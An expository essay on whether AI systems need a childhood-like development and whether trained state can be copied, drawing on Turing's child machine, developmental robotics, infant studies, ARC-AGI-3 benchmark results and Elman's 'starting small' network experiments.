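# Whether AI systems must develop as children do, and whether what one system has learned can be copied to others

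## What do "development" and "learned state" mean for a machine?

Most artificial intelligence systems in use today are trained. Their builders start with a program that can do almost nothing and expose it to data or experience until it behaves as they want. The idea is older than the name "artificial intelligence". The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind, which he called a child machine, and then educating it. His proposal raises the questions of whether an artificial system has to pass through anything like a childhood, and whether people could educate one system and then copy the result, so that later systems need not repeat the education. Some of the disagreement over these questions arises because people use "development", "required" and "copy" in several senses.

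### Turing's child machine

Turing made the proposal in the last part of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human by their answers. He wanted to know how to program a machine to play this game well. Turing observed that an adult mind's state depends on three things: its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience not described as education. He suggested programming only the initial state and leaving the rest to teaching, rather than trying to program the adult mind directly.

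Turing hoped that the initial state would be small. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He did not expect anyone to build a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this procedure to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He thought the procedure would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

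Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments, which he defined without reference to feelings. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before getting it right. Turing therefore wanted other channels too, so that the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language.

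Turing tried the method himself and it went badly. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) describes his design, which he called a P-type machine, as a computer that starts with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancels tentative lines of the program and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and Turing did not consider the experiment a success because his technique was too unlike the way people teach children. His other design, a network of simple units with random connections that training was supposed to organize, is closer to present practice, but the computers that could simulate it came too late for him.

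### How a neural network learns

A neural network is essentially a long arithmetic formula. Its inputs are numbers that represent, for example, the brightness of pixels or words in a text. The network multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies simple fixed functions to the sums, and repeats this over many layers to produce its output, which is also a set of numbers. At first the weights are mostly random and the output is useless. Training is the process of changing the weights.

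For that the engineers need a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the output they want. A toy case shows the procedure. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and computes w times its input, and suppose it ought to give 6 when the input is 2. Take the squared error as the loss:

loss = (2w − 6)²

If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss, meaning how fast it changes as w increases, is 4(2w − 6), which here comes to −16. A negative slope means that raising w lowers the loss. So the training program moves w a little in that direction, by 0.05 times the slope:

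new w = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The output is now 3.6 and the loss has dropped to 5.76. Another step brings w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. After enough steps, w is very close to 3, and the network gives the right answer although nobody typed in the 3.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn in the same way with billions of weights. The input is a stretch of text, the output is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the loss is low when the network gave a high probability to the word or piece that came next. The training program computes a slope for every weight at once, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this many times on new text.

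Turing asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change are less sweeping and hold only for a time, and he pointed to the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. In a neural network, the formula and the procedure for adjusting it usually stay fixed during training, while the weights change. Turing also expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, though still able to predict its behavior to some extent, which fairly describes the position of an engineer looking at a list of several billion weights.

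Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining is the first and largest, and it uses broad data. Fine-tuning is further training of the same network on a smaller or more specific body of data. According to *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026), a model usually acquires broad capabilities in pretraining, and developers then strengthen the conduct they want by fine-tuning and by training on the judgments of people or other AI systems.

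A training run is one complete training of a network from a given random starting point, called its seed. A checkpoint is a saved file of the network's weights, sometimes with the extra data that engineers need to resume training. An instance is one running system, and many instances can run from the same weights. Learned state is everything in a system that training or experience has changed and that affects what the system does next. Most of a neural network's learned state is in its weights, but a system that also keeps notes on its past work has learned state in those notes too.

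### Four things that "development" can mean

Human infants learn, learn some things before others, learn by acting, and grow while they learn. The word "development" covers all of these, which happen together in infants. A machine can have some of these without the others.

In the loosest sense, a machine develops if it learns anything. Anthony Oettinger's "shopping programme", which ran on an early computer at Cambridge in 1951, meets this definition. As Proudfoot recounts, it simulated a small child on a shopping tour. The program learned which shops in its simulated world stocked which goods, and when it later had to fetch an item it had already recorded, it went directly to the right shop. Oettinger himself described it as a child machine. But its record of what each shop stocks would be the same whichever shop it visited first, so its learning had nothing one would call a stage.

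Development can also mean learning in a fixed order. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning is a coarse order. A curriculum is a finer one, a deliberate arrangement of the training material, usually from easy to hard. Drechsler and Plump discuss "model raising", a proposal by Aydin and colleagues to arrange a language model's training texts in such a scaffolded order from the start. A model trained this way would still not choose which texts it received next.

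That changes when a machine learns by acting in the world. In Google Research's *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience*, engineers set robots to reach for a door and open it by trial and error. Each robot had a copy of a neural network that estimated the value of taking a given action in a given situation. The robots varied what they already did, and the variations that brought larger rewards became more frequent. A robot's actions therefore determine what experience it can learn from. If its arm never gets near the handle, it collects no experience of handles, even if it runs for a long time.

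Lastly, the learner's structure or body may change as it learns. Scientific American reported on an example by Xingyu Liu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues. They started with a five-fingered robot hand that could already pick up a hammer and drive a peg into a board, and they wanted a two-fingered gripper to do the same. They created a series of simulated robots whose shapes change gradually from the hand to the gripper, and each robot practices before the next takes over. Strictly speaking, no single body grows, but the skill passes from one robot to the next and has to adapt to each new body.

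Most claims that AI systems must develop go beyond saying that they must learn, which few people who train neural networks would deny. Development in this fuller sense is learning in which early stages shape what the learner can learn later, often through its own activity and with changes in the learner itself. Proudfoot reports that Turing hoped for a similar "snowball effect", in which each thing the machine had learned would make the next easier to learn. The order of learning, the learner's activity and changes in its body might each contribute to such an effect, but evidence about one does not settle whether the others do.

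### Four strengths of "required"

The word "required" can also mean two things. Someone who says that a machine must develop may mean that development is logically necessary, so that no machine could have an adult's abilities without it, whatever its builders knew and however long they worked. A single conceivable exception would refute this. Or they may mean that development is practically necessary, so that an exception is conceivable but no one could build it with the time, money and knowledge that people actually have.

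Other claims are about how much data or work learning takes. A machine without a childhood might reach the same abilities but need vastly more examples, in which case development is necessary for learning from little data. Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

Development may also be necessary only for a particular kind of result. Donald Michie discussed child machines with Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and later built learning machines himself. According to Proudfoot, he said in 2001 that AI should aim for a machine that is human-type as well as human-level. He described the human-type machine as a virtual person with whom a user could interact comfortably and whom a teacher could instruct by example and precept. One could consistently think that a machine needs a childhood to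 be human-type but not to reach human level at mathematics.

The claim that an intelligent machine requires education can be true in one of these senses and false in another, as Turing's own figures show. He said he would be surprised if satisfactory play in the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and he put his own output at about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would produce about 1.1 billion digits in fifty years, so they could write the whole adult program by hand "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". If that is even conceivable, education is not logically necessary.

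Turing remarked that in practice some faster method seemed desirable. In a lecture of about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he said that education "would in practice be an essential" if one wanted a reasonably intelligent machine reasonably soon. This practical conclusion, unlike the logical one, depends on the numbers assumed. At 10¹⁵ digits, the highest estimate of the brain's storage that he mentioned, the same sixty people would need roughly 46 million years. The calculation also assumes that they know what to write, which may be the harder part.

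Later readers tend to leave out the words "in practice". Proudfoot summarizes Turing's view as being that a child, human or machine, becomes intelligent only through education. González Fernández (2025), in *The Feasibility of Turing's Child-Machine*, writes that in Turing's project a programmed machine must be a child machine to become an adult mind, one that understands, judges and distinguishes. Both claims fit what Turing wrote if they describe a practical necessity, but if they describe a logical one, they conflict with his suggestion that sixty workers might program the machine directly.

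### Instances and their lineage

The copying proposal is to train one system until it is satisfactory and then duplicate it, whereas schoolteachers must begin again with every child. Duplicating a neural network seems, at first, to require only that an engineer copy the checkpoint to another machine and start a new instance from it. Google's robots already ran on copies of a neural network, but they were still learning at the time, while under the proposal the copying would come after the learning.

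Turing described learning as a search for a form of behavior that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion", and he thought there were probably very many satisfactory solutions. On this account, a machine is judged by its behavior, and the judge may know little about what produces it. Two machines could therefore both be satisfactory while differing internally.

Copying also departs from Turing's comparison with evolution, in which the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material. An experimenter can reuse a good structure but must still educate each new machine built with it, whereas a copied checkpoint retains much of the original machine's education.

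This is why it helps to distinguish an instance from its lineage, which is the instance together with the earlier systems from which it took its learned state. Suppose a developer pretrains a network, fine-tunes it, and starts a thousand instances from the final checkpoint. None of them has yet learned anything while running, but their lineage includes all the pretraining and fine-tuning. The claim that an AI system must develop can then mean that every instance must go through the process itself, or only that the process must have happened somewhere in its lineage. Even someone who believes that intelligence logically requires development could expect the thousandth instance to need none of its own. If the instances go on learning, each from different work, their learned states will differ, though they will still share the same lineage up to the checkpoint.

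## Why might a machine need something like a childhood?

Turing proposed educating a machine largely because writing an adult mind by hand would take too long. Later researchers have given stronger reasons. Several of them wrote before large language models existed, and their arguments can now be tested against these models. During pretraining, a language model has no body, does not choose what it reads, and reads texts in an order that mostly has nothing to do with what it has learned so far. If such a model can do something that an argument says requires a childhood, the argument is wrong about that requirement, though it may still be right that a childhood makes the ability easier to acquire or affects the kind of mind that results.

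### Too complex to program

Weng, McClelland and colleagues (2000), in *Computational Autonomous Mental Development*, asked American funding agencies to support a new field, in which machines would acquire their abilities as brains do. The group included computer scientists, psychologists and neuroscientists. In January 2001 Weng and colleagues, in *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, put their case to the readers of the journal *Science*. It comes down to four steps:

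1. A machine with an adult's range of abilities has to see, speak, move and plan in settings that its builders cannot foresee.
2. A programmer who writes for one task must first understand the task and then design a representation for it, that is, a fixed scheme for describing the part of the world that matters. Learning can adjust the numbers in the scheme, but the machine can never go beyond it.
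3. The principles by which a brain develops are simpler and more general than the world the brain learns about.
4. Builders should therefore program those principles and let the machine develop its abilities itself.

Their best evidence for the third step came from ferrets. Experimenters had connected the nerves from young ferrets' eyes to the pathway that normally carries sound. The hearing part of the cortex gradually developed a layout normally found in the seeing part, and the animals learned to do visual tasks with it. If one learning procedure can serve both sight and hearing, a programmer may not have to write a separate one for each.

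Weng and Zhang, in *Developmental Robots*, expressed the contrast in two short formulas. Let H be the human developer, T the task, E the conditions in which the robot will operate (on land or under water, say) and A the resulting agent. Traditional programming is then

A = H(E, T)

and the developmental approach is

A(0) = H(E).

The second formula omits T because the programmer does not know what the robot's owners will want to teach it. A(0) is the robot at "birth". From then on, teachers can influence it only through its sensors and moving parts, and they cannot access its internal representation.

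Weng's group built a robot called SAIL on this plan. A person pushed it along the corridors of a large building, and afterwards it could steer itself through similar corridors using two video cameras. It also had "good" and "bad" buttons, much like the pleasure and pain signals in Turing's design. Another team's robot, Darwin V, learned to recognize physical objects anywhere in its view by handling them.

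The negative half of this argument has held up well. *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Weng's project page, describes vision, speech and language as "too muddy to program effectively", and developers of language models, who do not write rules of grammar, would presumably agree. But the argument allowed for only two possibilities, a representation that people design for each task and a robot that lives in the world. Pretraining is a third, in which the representation forms in the weights. In Weng and Zhang's notation, H receives data instead of T.

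Weng and colleagues considered learning from data that people have edited, which they compared to spoon-feeding, and assumed it would be paired with a task-specific program. Although predicting the next word is formally one task, a network that does it well acquires abilities that nobody listed beforehand. So the argument gives good reason to think that a machine must learn most of what an adult knows, but it does not establish that the machine must learn in real time with its own sensors and limbs.

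### A body to learn with

The case for giving a machine a body comes mainly from research on infants. In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), the psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser defended the embodiment hypothesis, the idea that intelligence emerges when an agent interacts with an environment through its senses and movements. They argued that babies learn from correlations between their senses. When a baby turns an apple in its hand, what it sees and what it feels change together, which helps it discover regularities without a teacher. By moving around, it also encounters correlations that a motionless baby never would. Smith and Gasser concluded that starting as a baby in a physical, social and linguistic world is crucial to humans' flexible and inventive intelligence.

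They describe two experiments. In the first, a researcher placed a toy under a box with an opening on one side. Nine-month-old infants retrieved it more easily from an opaque box than from a transparent one, because when they could see the toy, they reached straight for it and hit the wall. In the second, Smith and two colleagues gave eight-month-olds either opaque or transparent buckets to play with at home, without instructing the parents. A month later, the infants who had played with opaque buckets still failed with the transparent box, while those who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the opening.

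In the other experiment, an adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B as the infant watches. After a few seconds, infants of eight to ten months reach for A again. They stop making this mistake at about the time they begin to move around by themselves. When researchers put infants who could not yet crawl into baby walkers, which made them mobile three to four months early, these infants also began to search correctly sooner.

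Because the experimenters changed the infants' experience rather than only observing it, the bucket study is strong evidence that bodily experience causes conceptual change in infants. It is much weaker evidence that the concepts have no other source. A language model receives descriptions of glass, windows and injured birds from many people who have touched glass. It may not get the same concept from these descriptions, but the bucket study cannot settle this because it tested only infants who could not read. Smith and Gasser also report that blind children acquire comparable spatial concepts through their other senses. This suggests that no particular sense is necessary, although blind children still have hands and move about.

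In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2024), Mark Stefik and Robert Price, researchers at the Californian laboratory PARC, retell a story by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li about a program that wrote captions for photographs. Given a tourist's picture of a Spanish square, the program described a bronze statue of a man on a horse as a man riding a horse down a street. Stefik and Price attribute the mistake to a lack of the experience children get from toy animals, merry-go-rounds and statues in parks. But the program dates from about 2015, and better pictures and captions might have taught it the distinction. A failure like this would support the case for embodiment only if it persisted however much passive data the system received.

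The argument is stronger when the ability is itself a kind of movement. Smith and Gasser point to passive walkers, devices whose alternating step comes largely from the mechanics of two linked legs that swing like pendulums. Part of what one might call knowing how to walk is therefore in the legs, and a machine without legs can at most describe that part.

### Simple skills first

Weng and colleagues also held that a robot must learn simple skills before the complex ones that require them, such as holding a pen before writing. Stefik and Price build their whole program on this idea. They call a sequence of interdependent skills a trajectory. Children, for example, learn to recognize objects, move their hands, sit, crawl and stand before they walk. Stefik and Price see similar trajectories for communicating, reading and expert work.

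Stefik and Price give the example of a toddler who sees his father standing at a closet with his arms full of presents and runs over to open the door. The child must recognize that other people have plans, infer his father's plan, and see that it will fail because his father can't open the door without dropping the presents. Stefik and Price object that mainstream AI aims for adult abilities without building up to them. They expect systems made this way to lack common sense and to make strange mistakes without noticing.

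Developmental robotics models how robots develop on how humans do. In *Developmental robotics*, Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003) say the field aims both to build better robots with ideas from child development and to use robots to test theories about children. An experimenter can give a robot a damaged sense or an abnormal upbringing, which would be unethical with a child. Lungarella and colleagues thought in 2003 that it might be too early to weigh the merits of particular projects because the field was so new.

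Two decades later, the approach had made only modest progress toward capable machines. Stefik and Price, who favor it, admit that the abilities of developmental AIs "so far do not surpass those of pre-toddler children". These systems can perceive, recognize and handle objects. Researchers have built separate computer models of planning, curiosity and language acquisition, but have not yet adapted them to learning in a body. Stefik and Price identify the main gaps as nonverbal communication, speech, and reading and writing. These gaps matter because people learn most of their advanced skills from other people. A system that lacks these abilities cannot follow a teacher's gestures or learn from books.

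Language models read and write although they never pointed at anything, babbled or stacked a block, so the order in which children learn is not the only possible one. I think the pen example is misleading because holding a pen is a prerequisite of writing only for a writer with hands. Lungarella and colleagues similarly note that an infant must control its gaze, head and trunk before it can reach well, whereas an industrial arm bolted to the floor has no trunk to steady. Other prerequisites belong to the skill itself. For example, a system that multiplies long numbers by the school method has to be able to add. Human development involves both kinds of prerequisite, and one has to separate those that come from the human body from those that belong to the skill before concluding anything about machines.

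Lungarella and colleagues report a subtler version of the idea: that early weakness is useful. A newborn's poor eyesight may protect it from more information than it could handle. Builders could impose a similar limit on a machine, but experiments would have to show whether it helps.

### A protected time to explore

In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik asks why childhood exists. She notes that, across many species, animals with longer childhoods tend to become more intelligent and flexible adults. She explains this by a conflict between exploring and exploiting. A creature that always uses the best method it knows will never find a better one, but if it keeps trying new methods, it does badly in the meantime. Childhood lets it search widely first, while others provide for it, and turn to focused planning later.

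Gopnik calls the child's search "high-temperature", a term from a search method that computer scientists call simulated annealing. The program moves step by step through possible solutions and sometimes accepts a worse one, so that it does not get stuck at the first fairly good solution it meets. The probability that it accepts a solution that is worse by an amount d is

probability = e^(−d/T)

where T is the temperature and e is about 2.718. If d is 1 and the temperature is 2, the program accepts the worse solution about 61 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.2 it does so less than 1 percent of the time. The program starts hot and cools down, as Gopnik thinks people do.

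A correlation across species cannot show that a long childhood produces intelligence, since large brains may simply take longer to grow. But suppose Gopnik is right about what childhood is for. A neural network in training already has a good deal of protection, because no one depends on its answers and its errors waste only computing time. Developers also commonly make large changes to the weights early and smaller ones later. A machine can therefore have a protected period without much else that resembles childhood.

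A network in pretraining may still lack the exploration, since it does not try anything out. Gopnik suggested that playful exploration might be the key to human innovation, and she placed such innovation far beyond AI's reach. Her claim about AI is now hard to defend without qualification. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades. OpenAI is describing its own product, and a proof is only one kind of invention, but the model had no playful childhood in Gopnik's sense.

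### Models that stop learning

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) gives the most detailed recent argument. It says that current models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. The world keeps changing and training data never covers every case, so a fixed model will eventually meet something it cannot handle. Human experts then have to collect new data and retrain or rebuild the model, whereas a child deals with the new case on its own. The paper concludes that machines must be able to direct their own learning if they are to work reliably in such a world.

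They divide the necessary machinery into three parts. The first, System A, learns by observing. Six-month-old infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as they can human ones, but by nine months they have specialized in human faces, apparently just from seeing so many. Pretraining on text also works this way. This kind of learning handles huge amounts of data well, but it cannot decide what to look at next and has trouble telling causes from correlations.

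System B learns by acting and adjusting to the results, as infants do when they learn to walk. It can discover new solutions but needs a very large number of attempts. System A can spare it many of these attempts by predicting the results of actions, and System B can collect the data from which System A would learn most. Roboticists already use representations from passive training to guide a robot's movements, which weakens the claim that a robot must acquire all its concepts through its own body.

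System M, for meta-control, determines which kind of learning takes place and when. It monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, and routes data between the other systems and a memory of past episodes. During sleep, for example, the brain shuts off most input and movement while it replays memories and goes on learning. Engineers do System M's job for a language model, for instance when they decide to end pretraining and begin fine-tuning.

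These three systems are hard to start. System A needs the data that good actions produce, System B needs perception to act well, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Animals escape this circle because they do not begin with random networks. Evolution has already shaped their brains. Dupoux and colleagues therefore propose two nested loops, which one can write slightly more simply than they do:

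A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

new φ = the φ that gives the lowest L(A₀…A_K, B₀…B_K)

The symbol φ stands for a set of numbers that serves as the genes. The first line builds a newborn agent from φ, with initial versions of Systems A and B and a complete System M. The second line is the inner loop, which represents childhood and later life. At each step, the agent interacts with its environment, Env, and M, which stays fixed, controls how Systems A and B change. After K steps, the life ends and the function L scores all of it, with a low score for a good life. The outer loop uses the score to choose better genes. People would design only the environments and L.

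The outer loop learns very slowly. An agent may take in millions of pieces of data during its life, but the outer loop gets only one, a score for φ at the end. Testing whether a small change in φ is an improvement means running another life, and Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lives. Even if each simulated life took only an hour of computing, a million would take about 114 years in sequence, or six weeks on a thousand machines. Dupoux and colleagues think autonomous systems with a broad scope are probably decades away.

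The argument by Dupoux and colleagues supports development as the way to obtain a machine that directs its own learning, but not as a requirement for other abilities. They also acknowledge the drawback that a system that goes on exploring is harder to keep to its intended objectives. "Essentially nothing" is too strong if one counts learned state outside the weights, because a deployed model can use what it has read or written earlier in the same task. They regard existing methods of adaptation during use as minor variations on a rigid system.

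### How much to know at birth

The two-loop proposal leaves open how much a system should gain from evolution and how much from childhood. In *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* (2005), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman and the biologist Jackie Chappell approach this question through the differences between animals. Precocial species, such as horses, have young that are competent soon after birth, while altricial species, such as humans, have young that are born helpless. Sloman and Chappell suggest that this spectrum helps clarify several seemingly endless debates in AI, including whether a robot needs any knowledge at birth or only a powerful way of learning.

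If there is a spectrum, neither answer has to be right for every robot, and the choice plausibly depends on the environment. Inherited knowledge is reliable when conditions hardly vary, so a long period of helplessness would be a waste. When conditions vary a great deal, that knowledge may be wrong, and learning is worth the delay. A robot for one warehouse might therefore need a quite different beginning from a robot for any household. This is a serious objection to the claim that intelligent machines in general must have a childhood.

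A blank start is not necessarily the natural choice for a household robot either. Sloman, Wyatt and colleagues, in *Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics*, include among their requirements the innate competences a robot needs to drive its learning in a variety of environments. A good learner may therefore need more built in from the start than a poor one. Chappell and Sloman, in *Natural and Artificial Meta-Configured Altricial Information-Processing Systems*, later examined the trade-offs that evolution and engineering share.

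A newly started instance of a trained language model is at the precocial extreme, since it can write an essay in its first minute. Unlike a foal's early abilities, however, this one was learned, during the training that produced the model. Engineers therefore have an intermediate option between innate knowledge and individual learning that isn't available to the animals Sloman and Chappell discuss.

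### A test with unfamiliar games

To test how well such a system copes with something new, Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing how quickly people and machines learn novel tasks, for example by counting the attempts each needs to learn a new video game. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month as their paper, presents a test of roughly this kind. It consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, and players have to work out by playing what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, keeps some of the games private so that developers cannot prepare for them.

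The first results seemed to strongly support the advocates of development. People could solve every game, while the best model scored about 0.5 percent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game for which engineers had built it a special harness (the software that connects a model to a game). It scored 0 percent on an unfamiliar game, because its success on the first had depended on the engineers' knowledge.

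By September 2026, the results were very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which is the same for all developers and lets a model keep notes of its own choice during a game. The model scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long records. The 62.7 percent score is the better one to compare with the March scores.

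The score also depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. The number of actions measures experience of the game but not the computing between moves, which was considerable. The 99.9 percent run cost almost $19,000.

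Astra learned within a game largely by keeping track of what had happened. Its notes contained a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it still had to make. OpenAI had found earlier that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed old material. The Decoder reported that the same model had scored 7.8 percent in the official harness. Changing what a system retains while it plays can thus greatly affect its score without any change to its weights.

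These results refute the claim that only a mind with a childlike past can learn an unfamiliar environment quickly through its own actions. Astra's training may have included practice in many interactive settings, and a defender of development might call that training a childhood. But this reply gives up most of the original claim, since the training required no human body and no human sequence of stages. It is also fair to call the games an easy kind of novelty. ARC Prize itself stresses that their rules are fixed and their goals are closed, and it does not regard Astra's success as proof of general intelligence. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers also warn that the record scores owe much to heavy optimization of the model's instructions.

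Later scores also support this. In *ARC Prize 2026*, a December article for the news site Paktechstan, Faisal (2026) reported that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent with a provider adapter. In a separate competition, whose winning programs are open source and run offline, the best entry on these games scored 72.56 percent.

None of these figures measures whether a system gets better at learning from one game to the next, which is closer to what Turing meant by a snowball effect. In the Standard harness, Astra uses its notes only within a single game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an entry from May 2026 that keeps updating its weights and carries them over from game to game. It scored 63.1 percent, but on public games that its developer could study in advance, so its score is not comparable with Astra's.

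## Do machines learn better from a child's data or in a child's order?

Some of the arguments for giving machines a childhood can be tested. If simple skills have to come first, a network trained on simple material first should learn better than one trained on everything at once. If children's surroundings are especially good for learning, a network should benefit from the kind of language children hear. Most of the experiments concern language, because researchers can easily count the words a child or a machine receives and control the order in which a machine receives them.

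### A network that had to start small

The best-known experiment is in *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993). The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word of a sentence in a language of about two dozen words that he had made up. Some sentences were simple, such as "cats chase dogs", and others contained relative clauses. In a sentence that begins "boys who Mary feeds", the next verb has to be plural to agree with "boys", so the network must retain that word through the singular "Mary feeds". The network received one word at a time, each as an arbitrary code that gave no hint of its meaning or grammar. Its only memory of earlier words was the state of its 70 internal units, which was fed back to it along with the next word.

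When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed. It sometimes matched a verb correctly to a noun many words earlier, yet got another verb wrong when the noun was right beside it. He then divided the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each, and the network went through each set five times. The share of complex sentences rose from none in the first phase to a quarter, a half, three quarters and finally all. This time the network learned the language and could handle new sentences. The probabilities it gave to possible next words scored 0.852 when compared with their actual frequencies, where 1 is a perfect match. Elman got both results several times, using different starting weights and settings.

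Elman saw a weakness in the comparison with children, who hear relative clauses from the beginning while their memory and attention span grow. He therefore ran a second experiment in which the network received the full language throughout and its memory grew. He wiped the network's feedback after every three or four words in the first phase, after every four or five in the next, and so on until the fifth phase, when he stopped wiping it. The first phase needed twelve passes instead of five, but the final result was as good as when he had introduced the sentences in stages.

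Elman explained both results the same way. The next word depends on its grammatical category, on singular and plural, on the objects that a verb can take, and on how deeply a clause is embedded. These factors interact in long sentences, and a network that has to learn them all at once reaches a makeshift solution that is right fairly often. A short memory works as a filter because only short sentences and fragments fit into it. The network can learn every factor except embedding from these, and what it has learned then narrows the search for how embedding works. Elman concluded that early limits may be necessary for mastering certain complex domains. If so, the learner itself sometimes has to change as it learns.

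### The same task without the staging

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, ran a similar network on similar languages and got the opposite result. They made most of their languages a little more like English by restricting who can do what. For example, only dogs bark, and only people feed animals. The languages differed in how far these restrictions also linked a noun to its relative clause. They trained the network 20 times on each of six languages in each of two orders, for a total of 240 runs. In half of the runs, the network trained from the start on a set of sentences that was 75 percent complex. In the other half, it started with simple sentences and worked up to this set.

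The networks that started with the full mixture did better overall, and a simple start gave no advantage in any of the six languages. On the language closest to Elman's, a full start reduced the error from about 2.6 to 0.024. The error is the divergence, which is zero when the network's probabilities are exactly correct.

Rohde and Plaut then looked for conditions in which a simple start would help. They raised the share of complex sentences to 100 percent and removed every link between a main clause and its relative clause, including agreement in number.

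| Final training material | Error with a full start | Error with a simple start |
|---|---|---|
| 75% complex, no links between clauses | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| 100% complex, links in number only | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 100% complex, links in number and meaning | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| 100% complex, no links between clauses | 0.105 | 0.064 |

The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance. In the last row, a simple start reduced the error by 39 percent. In that condition, the network has to remember a noun through a stretch of words that give no clue to it, and it gets no short sentences unless the experimenter supplies them. Rohde and Plaut considered such sentences unnatural because the words in between usually give some clue to the noun. For example, someone who hears about an animal "that barked all night" can tell it was a dog.

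They also tried settings close to Elman's, with much smaller starting weights and the squared error. Starting with the full language again gave a lower error than starting simple, 0.088 against 0.107, but both were more than twenty times the 0.0042 they got with their own settings. Elman's failure with the full language may therefore be due in large part to how he trained the network, although this doesn't explain why starting simple worked for him.

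According to Rohde and Plaut, such networks already learn simple regularities first. Connections between neighboring words are the easiest to find, and they help the network find connections between words farther apart. Starting with simple sentences therefore imposes an order that the network would have followed anyway, and may lead it to form representations that it later has to rebuild. They did not test Elman's growing memory in these runs, apart from some preliminary trials that seemed to give similar results.

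Part of the appeal of starting small came from a proof that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. It implies that a learner who hears only correct sentences, presented in an arbitrary way, cannot work out the grammar of most interesting kinds of language. Children seem to be in this position, so researchers looked for something that might help them, such as innate knowledge or Elman's early limits. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, objected that Gold's result does not apply if sentences occur with regular probabilities. In that case, a learner can draw conclusions from what it does not hear. Suppose a child's tentative grammar implies that a certain construction should turn up in one sentence out of ten. The probability of not hearing it in 50 sentences is then

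0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or half a percent, which is a good reason to revise the grammar. A network that predicts the next word gets this kind of evidence all the time, since it can compare each prediction with the word that follows.

### Early lessons that are hard to undo

Elman himself described a case in which starting small does lasting harm. Suppose a network has to learn the function "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and gives 0 otherwise. If the experimenter holds back one of the four possible cases, the one in which both inputs are 1, the network will typically learn "or", which gives 1 when at least one input is 1 and so fits the three cases it has seen. When the experimenter then adds the fourth case, the network cannot correct itself.

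One reason for this lies in the arithmetic of training. Let a be the network's output, between 0 and 1, and t the correct answer. With a squared error and the S-shaped output function common at the time, the size of the correction is proportional to

2(a − t) × a(1 − a)

Suppose the correct answer is 0. An undecided network with an output of 0.5 gets a correction of 0.25. A network that has learned "or" and outputs 0.99 is almost twice as wrong, but its correction is only about 0.02, because the last factor is nearly zero when the output is close to 0 or 1. The divergence measure that Rohde and Plaut used avoids this problem at the output. But Elman also pointed to a more general difficulty, which is that a network of this kind changes its weights in small steps and does not keep its earlier examples, so it cannot drop a hypothesis and re-examine the old evidence under a very different one.

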